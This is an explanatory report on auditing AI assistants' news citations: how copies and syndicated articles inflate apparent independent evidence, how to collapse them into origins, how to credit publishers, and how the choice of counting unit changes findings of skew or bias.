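As the number of reports grows, the independent equivalent approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that when reports share one source and otherwise err separately, *r* is the fraction of each report's error variance that comes from the source. A correlation of 0.5 means the passenger list and the miscounting contribute equally to that variance. The formula is exact only if the errors are normally distributed, all reports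 have the same error variance, and all pairs of reports have the same correlation.

The independent equivalent differs from the effective number of sources, which measures how evenly citations are spread. If an assistant cites the twelve newspapers that ran the agency story equally often, the effective number is 12, but the independent equivalent is 1. If it gives 90% of its citations to one report and 10% to a second, fully independent report, the effective number is 1.2 and the independent equivalent is 2.

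An auditor can use the formula to check whether the exact correlation matters. In the ferry baseline, the eight outlets with their own reporters count as eight if their errors are unrelated. The twelve newspapers add 1 if they are mechanical copies, for a total of 9. If the newspapers' editors checked so thoroughly that the correlation fell to 0.5, which seems unlikely, the newspapers would add 1.8, for a total of 9.8. So even a large error in the correlation changes the total by less than one. Ignoring the copying and treating all the pages as independent gives 20, more than twice either total.

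### What happens when reports are wrongly treated as independent

Bara simulated the effect of treating dependent reports as independent. The paper's title borrows the term "Sybil" from computer security, where one participant in a Sybil attack pretends to be many. In the simulation, a source measures a hidden quantity with some error, and each report on the source adds a further error of the same size, so the correlation between the errors of any two reports is 0.5. Bara combined the reports once allowing for the shared source and once treating them as independent, and each time calculated intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

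With one report, the intervals from both methods contained the true value close to 95% of the time. With 32 reports, the intervals that allowed for the shared source still contained it 95% of the time, but those that assumed independence did so only 38.1% of the time. The extra reports had made those intervals much narrower without making the estimates much more accurate.

Bara then repeated the test with a small language model that read short memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. When 32 estimates came from one memo, intervals calculated as if the estimates were independent contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, both these intervals and those from the method that tracked sources contained it 92.7% of the time.

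The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors, which add to the error in the memo itself. Counting both raises the correlation between estimates from 0.33 to 0.81, so 32 estimates from one memo are worth about 1.2 independent ones instead of 2.8. Websites that use the same language model to summarise a press release may share mistakes for the same reason.

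An auditor can't work out the correlation from the pages alone. Bara considers two reports that agree on a claim, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If one copied the other, the probability that the claim is true is 70%. If they are independent, it is 84.5%. The reports look the same either way, so any rule that estimates this probability from their content alone must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases.

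### How people and language models treat copies

People often fail to discount repeated reports. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when the articles relied on different ones. This happened even right after participants had said that a consensus of independent sources was more believable. Bara cites another 2019 study, by Enke and Zimmermann, which found that people systematically double-count information from a common source.

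Some language models make the same mistake. *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the CC-News study, asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, whom the models could know nothing about. The models saw either one report of a claim or three reports under the names of different invented outlets. One condition added a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with the note | Three reports in different words |
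|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of a report were much more persuasive than one for the first two models. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Flash had little room for an increase because it already accepted most single reports. Newer assistants may behave differently, since the first two models are small and the Gemini models date from 2025.

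Outlet names made a large difference. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Twelve newspapers printing the same agency story would therefore look persuasive to models like these, because each has a different name.

The note had no significant effect on the two small models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It had accepted 64% of the claims from a single report, so it should have accepted about as many with the note if it had counted the copies as one report. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. The researchers conclude that it treated the note as a warning and did not count sources.

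Removing the copies was more reliable than describing them. In a simulated stream of news, each false claim had one original report and ten verbatim copies. The researchers showed the judges either all the reports or only one from each cluster the detector had found. When the judges saw one per cluster, the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 33%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 63% to 47%. All four judges improved, and none of their acceptance rates for true claims fell by more than 4.2 percentage points. The judges still accepted many false claims, partly because the simulated detector missed 8% of copies. With ten copies, there was a 57% chance that it would miss at least one, which would then look like a second source.

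The researchers also inserted claims into real news articles and ran the detectors on them. Phi4's acceptance of copied false claims fell from 57% to 9%, and Llama 3.2's from 56% to 7%. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the same text detector had found the groups of copies used in the test. Rewrites by a language model avoid that problem, and with the entity-novelty test added, phi4's acceptance of reworded false claims fell from 67% to 14%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance of true claims had also depended on repetition.

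More capable models can also count one origin twice. Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on papers from medical trials. In each of three sets, it picked out the paper from a separate trial in all ten attempts. But when asked in a separate prompt to weigh the evidence for a medical claim, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts per set. Telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four of five attempts to none in each of two further sets, and it still credited the independent trial.

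### When counting once discards evidence

Telling a model to count each source once can also make it less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave language models problems with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources. Each source issued three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. They varied how closely the errors in a source's reports were related, and used Bayes' rule to calculate exactly what three agreeing reports from one source were worth as evidence.

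| Dependence between one source's reports | Exact value of three agreeing reports | Value from the formula for *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values are in units of one independent report. The formula for the independent equivalent slightly overestimates the values in the middle rows because it assumes normally distributed errors, while these reports could only be right or wrong. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth.

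The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is bad advice at a dependence of 0, because the three reports share a source label but err independently, as three reporters from one agency might if each interviewed a different witness. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had given almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. When given it, they followed it perfectly, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. At full dependence, the instruction did no harm, because counting the source once is then correct.

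The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction helped it when dependence was high. The instruction reduced its typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3 at full dependence, but increased it from 12 to 21 at zero dependence.

The researchers also tried a gentler note explaining that a copy adds nothing, but that different reports from one source may add something, depending on how they came about. This note did almost no harm to any of the four main models at any level of dependence, but when the reports were fully dependent, it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did.

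These models were told how reliable and how dependent the reports were, which auditors don't know. With exact figures, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave almost exactly the right probability in all 998 problems. When the researchers described the dependence in words instead, Opus 5.5 did so in 319 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. An auditor who knows only that two pages share a source is in a similar position. The auditor can safely count verbatim reprints as one report. For pages with some reporting of their own, the auditor could calculate the result at a low and a high correlation and report the range.

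## What to count and whom to credit after collapsing

After grouping the copies, an auditor has to choose what to count, and the right unit depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. The search results for the ferry sinking contain twenty pages from twenty outlets but only nine origins, and the outlets could have anywhere from one owner to twenty.

### Pages, outlets, owners and origins

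Counting pages suits questions about links, such as whether they work and whether they lead to the article behind an answer. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put 200 queries to Grok 3 and found that 154 of its citations led to error pages. An auditor who recorded only site names could have missed this, because an invented address can contain a real site name. But page counts exaggerate variety, since one article can have several addresses. Bing's post on duplicate content mentions printer-friendly versions and addresses that differ only in capital letters or a final slash.

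Counting outlets suits questions about visibility and traffic. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, describes such an audit by the British think tank IPPR. On average, 34% of each AI tool's links to journalism went to a single news brand. IPPR warned that if publishers with licensing deals appear more prominently, smaller and local outlets could be shut out. A list of original sources doesn't help check this, because it omits local newspapers when they print agency copy.

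The main objection to collapsing is that if an auditor replaces the newspaper in the ferry's home port and eleven others with the agency, an assistant that never links to local newspapers can look the same as one that often does. The home port's newspaper may be the one that people there know, and it needs their visits to pay for its own reporting on the town. The objection is decisive for an audit of traffic but much weaker for an audit of evidence, because the name at the top of a page doesn't change who did the reporting.

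Counting owners suits questions about media power, but it can be a poor guide to reporting because one owner may have several newsrooms that work separately. In October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. An auditor who counts owners would count the two as one from that date, even if neither newsroom had changed how it worked.

Ownership records also go out of date. Carragher and Carley compared their ownership labels for 638 American news sites with an independent directory, and the owners matched for 73.5%. The figure rose to 93.6% when they also accepted a site's previous owner as a match.

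Counting origins suits questions about evidence, but origins take the most work to establish and often remain unknown. Some origins, such as a coastguard officer at a press conference, have no outlet that a reader could visit or an assistant could cite. An auditor who has already built the clusters can report both outlets and origins, so that the local newspapers still appear in the results.

The unit can also be smaller than a page. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) designed a system for paying publishers whose work appears in AI answers. A language model splits each article into single facts and comments, which the researchers call lego blocks, and merges blocks that make the same claim. They tested the system on 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States, all from one hour on June 28, 2026. This unit works well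 for pages that mix agency copy and original reporting. However, the model merges all reports of the same fact, whether publishers copied it or found it independently, so one block can have several origins.

### Counting once or relabelling

An auditor who has chosen origins as the unit can treat the twelve newspapers' results in two ways. Counting once replaces them with a single entry for the agency. Relabelling keeps all twelve but credits each to the agency, so each result keeps its weight.

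| Treatment of the ferry baseline | Entries | Agency's share | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlets, with no collapsing | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Relabelled by origin | 20 | 60% | 2.6 |
| Each origin counted once | 9 | 11% | 9 |

The effective number for the relabelled baseline is 1 / (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²), or 2.6. It is low because one origin now has most of the weight.

Relabelling shows what share of the search results came from the agency. A person who opens one of the twenty results at random has a 60% chance of reading the agency's story. Counting the story once shows how many separate accounts the search returned. This count doesn't reflect how many editors chose to print the story, twelve in this case, so it is right for judging evidence but not for judging what readers are likely to see.

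Auditors who count copies of a story once also have to decide whether to count it once per question or once in the whole audit. If the agency's story appears in the results for fifty questions, counting it once in the whole audit gives it the same weight as a story that appears for one question. Counting it once per question avoids this.

### Cutting the list before or after collapsing

Auditors usually keep only the top of each list of search results, and the baseline depends on whether they cut the list before or after collapsing. Suppose the first six results for a question are copies of one agency story and the next four each have a different origin. An auditor who takes the top five and then collapses them is left with one origin. An auditor who collapses all ten first has five origins and keeps them all. The agency's share of the baseline is 100% for the first auditor and 20% for the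 second.

Collapsing copies before cutting the list to length is the better order for an audit of evidence, because it shows the separate accounts that the search could supply. Cutting first shows what someone who reads five results would find. If copies are collapsed first, the auditor has to collect more results than the final list needs, because nobody knows in advance how many will be copies. The origins that replace the copies also come from further down the ranking and may be less relevant.

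The auditor should look for copies across the whole baseline, not separately in each question's results. A separate check would miss two newspapers' copies of the agency story if they appeared for different questions. Mobius and colleagues measured how much difference this makes.

| Where the researchers looked for the same block | Average publishers per cited block | Blocks with only one publisher |
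|---|---|---|
| Articles retrieved for one query | 1.23 | 86.2% |
| All articles in the collection | 22.4 | 27.2% |

These figures overstate copying because they include independent reports of the same fact and because the researchers chose a war that many outlets were covering at once. But they show that a fact can look exclusive in one list of results when many other publishers have it.

### When copying chooses the questions

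Copying can affect an audit before the auditor runs any searches. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested what AI models knew about Canadian news. To choose the stories, they collected social media posts from 79 national news outlets and grouped the posts by subject. They ranked each day's stories by the number of outlets that covered them and by likes, shares and comments. They kept the top two stories in English and the top one in French, which gave 2,267 stories over 777 days.

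A rule like this ranks an agency story that forty outlets reprint above an investigation that only one newspaper publishes, so more of the questions will be about subjects that agencies cover. Collapsing the search results later can't correct this, because no question was written about the investigation.

The rule suited Bridgman and Owen's purpose of testing models on the most prominent news. Counting outlets instead of posts also prevented one busy outlet from pushing a story up the ranking. An auditor interested in evidence could instead rank events by their number of origins, or choose clusters at random so that a story with one report has the same chance of selection as a story with forty.

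### Whom to credit for a cluster

An auditor who wants to name a publisher for each cluster can credit the earliest page, the original publisher or the page the assistant linked, or can split the credit equally among everyone who carried the story.

Mobius and colleagues compared an equal split with a rule that credits only the first publisher. Under the equal split, if an answer uses *n* facts, each fact is worth 1/*n*, and its publishers share that amount equally. They also tried a rule based on indispensability, which treats an incomplete answer as worthless. For each possible order of adding publishers and their facts, this rule gives all the credit to the publisher that completes the answer. A publisher's share is its average credit across all the orders.

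Suppose an answer about the ferry uses the number of survivors and a fisherman's account of the rescue. The agency reported the number first, and its twelve client newspapers also report it. Only one radio station has the fisherman's account.

| Publisher | Equal split | First publisher | Indispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3.8% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Each of the twelve newspapers | 3.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
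| Radio station | 50% | 50% | 92.9% |

The station gets so much credit in the last column because the answer is incomplete without it. It gets no credit only if it arrives before all thirteen other publishers, which happens one time in fourteen.

In the real data, 137 premium publishers (the researchers' term for established outlets with large reporting operations) received 41.9% of the credit under the equal split. Under the first-publisher rule, they received between 46.3% and 49.6%, depending on how the researchers handled missing publication times. When the researchers looked for shared facts only within each query's results, the two rules gave almost identical shares, because nearly every fact seemed to have only one publisher.

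The indispensability rule gave premium publishers 49.6%, but it favoured different outlets within that group. It is also the most sensitive to detection errors. If a program fails to match two wordings of one fact, each publisher seems to have an exclusive and may receive a large share it hasn't earned.

The first-publisher rule, which credits the earliest page, depends on publication times, which are often missing or wrong. Of the 7,553 pages in the study, 966 had no time and 3,043 had a time of exactly midnight, probably because the site had given only a date. A page stamped midnight seems to precede everything else published that day. One specialised information site ranked 95th when credit was split equally but fourth under the first-publisher rule, ahead of almost every newsroom. The researchers think its recorded times made it look early. Even with accurate times, the first outlet to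 publish may not be the first to have found something out. For example, a newspaper might put an agency's story online before the agency's own site does.

**Original publisher.** Crediting the organisation that did the reporting is fairest to that organisation, but the auditor has to identify it, and the assistant and the reader may both be unable to open its page. Bridgman and Owen asked four AI models with web search about 140 recent articles. The models' answers covered the distinctive reporting 64% of the time when the article was paywalled and 70% when it was free. For most stories, the models found a free version elsewhere. If an auditor then credits the paywalled original, the audit records a citation to a page the assistant may never have opened.

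Auditors can also be too quick to assume which outlet is the original. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from BBC articles published the same day. Three cited the BBC in under 1% of their responses but answered more than 84% of the questions correctly. The BBC restricts AI crawlers, which may explain why some chatbots rarely cite it. Some of the pages they did cite may have repeated the BBC's reporting, while others may have come from reporters who covered the same events themselves.

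Crediting the **page actually linked** requires no guesswork about origins and shows where a reader would go. But the assistant may choose almost arbitrarily among copies, so one of the twelve newspapers gets credit for work that none of them did. Sometimes it is also unclear which page was linked. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini's API returned redirect addresses, which their software could not trace to the underlying pages.

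Splitting credit equally among the publishers in a cluster needs no dates and tolerates small errors, since one wrongly added publisher barely changes the shares in a large cluster. It also gives some credit to every publisher with a cited fact, while the first-publisher rule leaves 34.6% of them with none. But an equal split penalises the outlets that others copy most. One premium broadcaster received 4.7% of all credit under the first-publisher rule and 0.6% under the equal split. The equal split also favours opinion over reporting, because the average cited news fact had 35.1 publishers to share the credit and the average comment had 5.6.

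An auditor can record the linked page for every citation and add the original publisher where it is known. The linked page is an observation that others can check, but the original publisher is often an inference.

### What Bing and Google advise

Search companies face the same choice whenever they find several copies of a page. Bing's post describes language models picking one page to represent a group of near-duplicates, but it doesn't give a similarity threshold or explain how the models choose.

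Publishers can try to influence the choice with a canonical tag, a line in a page's code that gives the address of the preferred version. Bing advises publishers to ask syndication partners to add one that points to the original article. It also suggests letting partners publish excerpts, with a link to the original, instead of whole articles.

Google, however, states on its help page *Avoid article duplication in Google News* that a canonical tag on syndicated copies "is not recommended because syndicated articles are often very different in overall content" from the originals. It instead advises syndication partners to add a "noindex" tag, which tells Google to leave the page out of its index. One version applies only to Google News, and another also covers Google Search. Google still accepts canonical tags for articles that appear at several addresses on one site.

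Google distinguishes between licensed and unlicensed copies in its rules on what sites must block from Google News. It encourages sites that republish with permission to block their copies, so that it can credit the original. Sites that scrape all or nearly all of an article without adding clear value must block the copy, even if they have replaced some words with synonyms.

If a newspaper's syndication partners follow Google's advice for Search, their copies of its articles disappear from a baseline built with Google but may remain in Bing's index. An assistant that relies on Bing's index could then cite copies that the baseline lacks, and the auditor might mistake this for a preference for the partners' sites.

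### How often assistants cite the copy

The Tow Center gave an early indication that assistants cite copies instead of originals. In February 2025, its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, asking for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results, but the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly.

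Some answers identified the right article but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited one of its articles through Yahoo News. Search Engine Journal describes similar cases from the Tow Center's earlier test of ChatGPT, published in November 2024. ChatGPT linked to an unauthorised copy of a *New York Times* article and to a syndicated copy of an *MIT Technology Review* article, although *MIT Technology Review* allowed ChatGPT's crawler.

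The Tow Center ran each query only once and did not report how often the tools cited copies overall. The tools have also changed a great deal since, so these cases are best treated as historical examples.

A larger count from 2026 suggests that syndicated articles make up a small part of all citations. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations [New Data]* covers 4 million citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's two AI search features, collected in the week starting January 27, 2026. Syndicated articles received 6.2% of the citations to news publications and 0.9% of all citations.

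BuzzStream, which serves public relations teams, looked for copies on known syndication sites such as Yahoo and MSN. It also flagged articles whose author didn't match the publication and checked them by hand. This method would miss an agency story under a staff reporter's name, and BuzzStream notes that some sites reprint press releases without labelling them. Most of its 3,600 prompts were about well-known brands, such as whether Sony is better than Bose. Answers to questions about breaking news might cite many more copies.

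Stacker, a company that distributes clients' articles to news sites, made a more direct comparison. Its *How Earned Media Distribution Expands AI Visibility* followed eight stories, each of which appeared on a brand's own site and, in full, on hundreds of news sites. The copies carried canonical tags pointing to the original. Stacker asked five AI platforms questions related to the stories, which gave 944 combinations of question and platform.

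| Version cited in the answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Copies only | 19.2% |
| Original only | 7.6% |
| Both | 8.3% |
| Neither | About 66% |

Answers that cited only copies were about two and a half times as common as answers that cited only the original. The canonical tags didn't keep assistants from citing the copies, although the copies also far outnumbered the originals.

Stacker says distribution raised citations by 325%, from 8% of answers to 34%. But the 8% leaves out answers that cited the original together with a copy. With those included, the original appeared in about 16% of answers, so the copies roughly doubled the number of answers that cited the story in some form. Even this doubling may exaggerate the effect, because an assistant might have cited the original if no copies had existed.

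Stacker also treats an answer that cites both versions as a sign that "multiple independent sources" support the information, but both links lead to the same article, so the sources are not independent.

BuzzStream's 6.2% is a share of news citations across a wide range of prompts, while Stacker's 19.2% comes from questions written to match stories that already had hundreds of copies. Neither figure measures how often assistants prefer a copy of an ordinary news story when the original is also available.

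### Wrong credit and skewed evidence

When an assistant links to a copy, the publisher of the original can complain that it did the work and another site got the link. It may lose few visits, since Mobius and colleagues cite a finding that people click a link inside an AI summary in only about 1% of searches that show one. But it also loses recognition, and if it had tried to keep its work out of AI answers, as *USA Today* had, a copy can still put the work there.

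In Bridgman and Owen's test with web search, 52% of responses linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. An auditor who counts only links would overstate how often readers learn whose reporting they are reading.

A complaint about skewed evidence is instead about the effect on the reader. It arises when an assistant's citations favour some original sources over others, or when several links look like separate accounts but all lead to the same one.

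Either problem can occur without the other. When Perplexity Pro linked to a syndicated copy of a *Texas Tribune* article, the newspaper lost the link, but the reader could still see its reporting. An assistant that cites three newspapers with the same licensed agency story may credit everyone properly, if each page names the agency, and still give the reader only one account. Replacing the three links with one to the agency's own site would make it clear that there is only one account, but the reader would still need a report from another origin to check the story.

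The two complaints also need different tests. An auditor checks credit by comparing each linked page with the original, and checks evidence by comparing the origins behind the citations with those in the baseline. The second test can't detect wrong credit, because a copy and its original have the same origin.

An outdated copy can cause both problems at once. If the agency corrects the number of survivors and the assistant links to a newspaper copy that still has the old figure, the agency loses the link and the reader gets the wrong number.

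## How collapsing changes which citations look skewed

Two auditors with the same citations and baseline can reach opposite verdicts if only one of them collapses copies, as an invented example shows.

A company recalls a space heater that has caused house fires, and an auditor asks two assistants about the recall. An independent search for the same question returns 20 pages, which come from five origins. Twelve pages carry a news agency's story. Two carry a local paper's investigation of one of the fires, one on the paper's own site and the other on a national news portal that licensed it. Four reprint the company's press release. The last two are the regulator's recall notice and an article by a trade journal's own reporter.

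Assistant One gives five citations, one to each origin. Assistant Two also gives five, three to copies of the agency story, one to the press release and one to the local paper.

| Origin | Baseline pages | Baseline share by page | Baseline share by origin | One's citations | Two's citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 12 | 60% | 20% | 1 | 3 |
| Local paper | 2 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
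| Company press release | 4 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator | 1 | 5% | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Trade journal | 1 | 5% | 20% | 1 | 0 |

The shares by page credit each origin with all of its pages, which is relabelling. The shares by origin count each origin once.

Counted by page, One's citation shares differ from the baseline's by 40, 10, 0, 15 and 15 percentage points. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.40. Two's shares differ by 0, 10, 0, 5 and 5 points, for a distance of 0.10. No other set of five citations would come closer to the baseline than Two's. An auditor who counts pages would report that One is heavily skewed away from the agency and that Two is almost neutral.

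When links are counted by origin, One matches the baseline exactly, so its distance is 0. Two's three agency links collapse into a single origin, which leaves it with three origins at 33% each. It is 13.3 points above the baseline on each of those and 20 points below on both the regulator and the trade journal. Its distance is now 0.40, the same as One's was before collapsing.

Much of the change comes from the regulator and the trade journal. By page, the regulator has a 5% share, which is only a quarter of a citation out of five, so leaving it out barely counts against Two. By origin, the regulator provides one of only five separate accounts of the recall, so leaving it out counts four times as much.

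### Using the same rule on both sides

An auditor might collapse only one of the two lists, perhaps because the baseline is long and has many obvious repeats while each answer has only a few links. The comparison then mixes two units, because one list counts each group of copies once and the other counts every copy.

| What the auditor collapses | One's distance | Two's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.10 |
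| Citations only | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Baseline only | 0 | 0.40 |
| Citations and baseline | 0 | 0.40 |

If the auditor collapses only the citations, the agency has 33% of Two's citations but 60% of the baseline, so Two seems to neglect the agency even though three of its five links lead to the agency's story. The distance of 0.37 therefore measures neither how Two distributes its links nor how many separate accounts it offers.

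Collapsing only the baseline gives Two 0.40, the same as collapsing both, but this is a coincidence. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss that the excess is distributed differently. With only the baseline collapsed, the agency has 60% of the citations and 20% of the baseline, so all the excess falls on the agency. With both collapsed, the excess is spread evenly over the three origins Two cites.

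The auditor should also combine both lists before detecting copies. Suppose Two had linked to the agency story on a thirteenth site, which the search didn't return. If the auditor clustered the citations separately, that page would look like a source missing from the baseline. In the combined list, it would match the other twelve copies.

People who evaluate search engines have faced the same choice. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation in which research groups submitted ranked search results and judges rated their relevance. The judges rated only one passage from each cluster of near-duplicates. The organisers could then remove the repeats from every group's results, or keep them and give every copy the judged passage's rating. Either way, the same rule applies to the results and the ratings. The organisers kept the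 repeats because otherwise anyone who reused the ratings would also have to remove copies first, with more chances for error.

They also scored the submissions both ways. For most submissions, a higher share of the top ten passages was relevant when copies counted, because systems had returned several copies of the same relevant passage. But the order of the systems stayed mostly the same, and scores hardly changed on a measure that gives more weight to higher ranks. This is some evidence that collapsing needn't overturn a comparison. However, copies of a relevant passage all count as relevant, no matter who wrote them. Citation audits measure whose work gets the links, so copies matter more there.

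### When a whole category looks neglected

Auditors often group sources into categories such as local press, state media or left-leaning outlets. Copies can distort the totals for these categories even more than they distort the shares of single sources, because the sites that carry a story may belong to a different category from the outlet that first published it.

Suppose nine of the twelve agency pages are on local newspapers' sites and three are on national ones. Adding the local paper's own page puts ten of the 20 baseline pages on local sites, so local press makes up 50% of the baseline when counted by page. It makes up 20% when counted by origin, because only one of the five accounts comes from a local newsroom.

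Assistant One links to the agency story on a national site, so its only local link is to the local paper's investigation. Local press gets 20% of One's citations. A critic could accuse One of neglecting local press if the baseline is counted by page, where the local share is 50%, but the share is also 20% when the baseline is counted by origin.

The accusation is fair if it is about visits to local papers' sites, but wrong if it is about local reporting, because One cited the only local reporting there was.

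The figure by page also depends on which copy of a story an assistant links to, which makes almost no difference to the reader. If Assistant One had linked to one of the nine local copies of the agency story instead of a national copy, local press would have 40% of its citations, but the text would be the same. Assistant Two could also appear to favor local press. If its three agency links all lead to local sites, local press has 80% of its citations, but only one of the five links leads to original local reporting.

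After collapsing, the auditor has to label each item by its origin instead of the site that carried it. The agency's story then counts as agency reporting wherever it appears, and the four reprints of the press release count as the company's own statement. The same applies to political labels. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that left-leaning and centre outlets received over 98% of the news citations in its data, and described this as a liberal bias. If some of those links led to agency stories, the labels describe the sites that carried them and are weak evidence of any leaning in the stories.

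The choice of measure can matter as much as the unit. In Carragher and Carley's data, AI citations were 1.57 times as concentrated as news traffic when they counted outlets and 1.38 times when they grouped outlets by owner. Grouping shrank the gap as a ratio but widened it from 445 to 600 points on the Herfindahl index, because it raised the index for traffic too. The comparison by owner also covers fewer countries, so the unit may not explain the whole change.

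### From skew to bias

An accusation of bias needs more than a skew. It usually rests on an argument like this one.

1. The baseline shows what the assistant could have cited.
2. Each result in the baseline is a separate source.
3. A neutral assistant would cite sources in proportion to their shares of the baseline.
4. This assistant's shares differ from the baseline's, so it isn't neutral.

**Availability.** Researchers who study bias in news coverage have long had trouble with the equivalent of the first premise, because judging which stories a newspaper chose to cover requires knowing all the stories it could have covered. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) quotes an earlier description of that set as "unknowable and unidentifiable". Auditors of AI citations can at least run a search, but a search engine makes its own selection. *Auditing Google's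 Search Algorithm* (2024) collected 143,976 results from Google's News tab for 2,298 queries in Brazil, Britain and the United States. A few outlets dominated the results, which were also skewed by the outlets' popularity and political stance and by how recent the articles were. An assistant could differ from such a baseline because it corrects some of these skews.

Copying does little harm to this premise. Twelve copies of the agency story do show that the story was available.

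**Separateness.** Copying makes the second premise false. In the heater example, the 20 results contain five separate sources. Counting copies as separate evidence can also distort a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many trials. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes a meta-analysis in which covert duplicate publication inflated a treatment's apparent benefit by 23%. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, argues that counting evidence twice is a more serious problem for meta-analysis than missing studies, although it has received less attention.

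The third premise, proportion, is much less plausible once the second has failed. If neutrality means matching shares of pages, a neutral assistant has to give the agency's story three of its five links, and Two is about as neutral as an assistant can be.

Such a standard would also reward copying. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fair ranking* of this problem in ranking systems designed to be fair to sellers or publishers. Some of these systems give every listed item a share of users' attention, so a provider can gain by listing near-duplicates. If the company in the heater example placed its press release on 16 more sites, the release would have 20 of 36 pages. An assistant that matched page shares would then have to give the company more than half of its citations, although the company had said nothing new. The company's share would stay at 20% if the baseline counted origins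 instead of pages.

Collapsing makes the second premise true but doesn't establish the third, because giving five origins equal shares is also a convention. If a user asks whether a particular model of heater is affected, the best answer may cite only the regulator's notice. That answer would have a distance of 0.95 by page and 0.80 by origin, so it would count as extremely skewed under either method.

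Nobody knows the correct shares. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) notes that bias in statistics means a systematic departure from a true value, and that news coverage generally has no such value. It recommends looking for differences between publishers or over time instead. An auditor can likewise compare assistants on the same questions without deciding what the right shares are, but still has to choose a unit for the comparison.

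### When citing each origin once is good curation

Research on search engines provides a justification for Assistant One's behaviour. Fröbe and colleagues describe Bernstein and Zobel's novelty principle, which treats a relevant page as irrelevant if the user has already seen a near-duplicate of it in the same results. In their example from a standard test collection, 40 of the 47 relevant pages for one topic were near-duplicates of a single Wikipedia article. If judges looked at each page in isolation, a search engine could fill its first page of results with those copies and score perfectly, but the user would learn no more than from one of them.

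An assistant has room for even fewer links than a page of search results, so every repeated link takes the place of another account. For a user who wants to know what happened with the heaters, One's five links are clearly better than Two's because they include the regulator's notice and the trade journal, while Two uses two of its links for text the user already has.

This holds only if the additional origins are relevant and reliable. The company's press release is a separate origin, but its account of the fires is less trustworthy than the regulator's. An assistant that always looked for five origins would sometimes have to include an irrelevant or unreliable one. Repeated links can also be useful. If the agency's page is behind a paywall, a second link to a free copy helps the reader, as long as the assistant makes clear that both pages carry the same story. And if the question is how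 widely newspapers covered the recall, the twelve copies are evidence of that coverage.

### A skew that survives collapsing

Suppose an auditor collapses both lists over a thousand questions and finds that an assistant cites local papers' own reporting half as often as the baseline returns it. Copying could then explain the gap only through detection errors, but other innocent explanations would remain.

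The papers may have blocked the assistant's crawler. Grossman and colleagues found that generative search engines are significantly less likely than ordinary Google results to include sites that block Google's AI crawler. Freshness and relevance could also play a part. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) lists both, along with how much each source published, as possible reasons why Google showed some news sources more than others. Assistants also cite only a few pages per answer, which may make some extra concentration unavoidable, as Carragher and Carley note.

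Comparing an assistant's citation shares with a baseline is what discrimination researchers call a benchmark test. A benchmark test of a bank's lending might find that it grants loans to 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. Gaebler and Goel (2024) explain in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that such a test can suggest discrimination where there is none if the analyst lacks information that the bank used, such as applicants' savings. An auditor of citations lacks most of the information that the assistant used.

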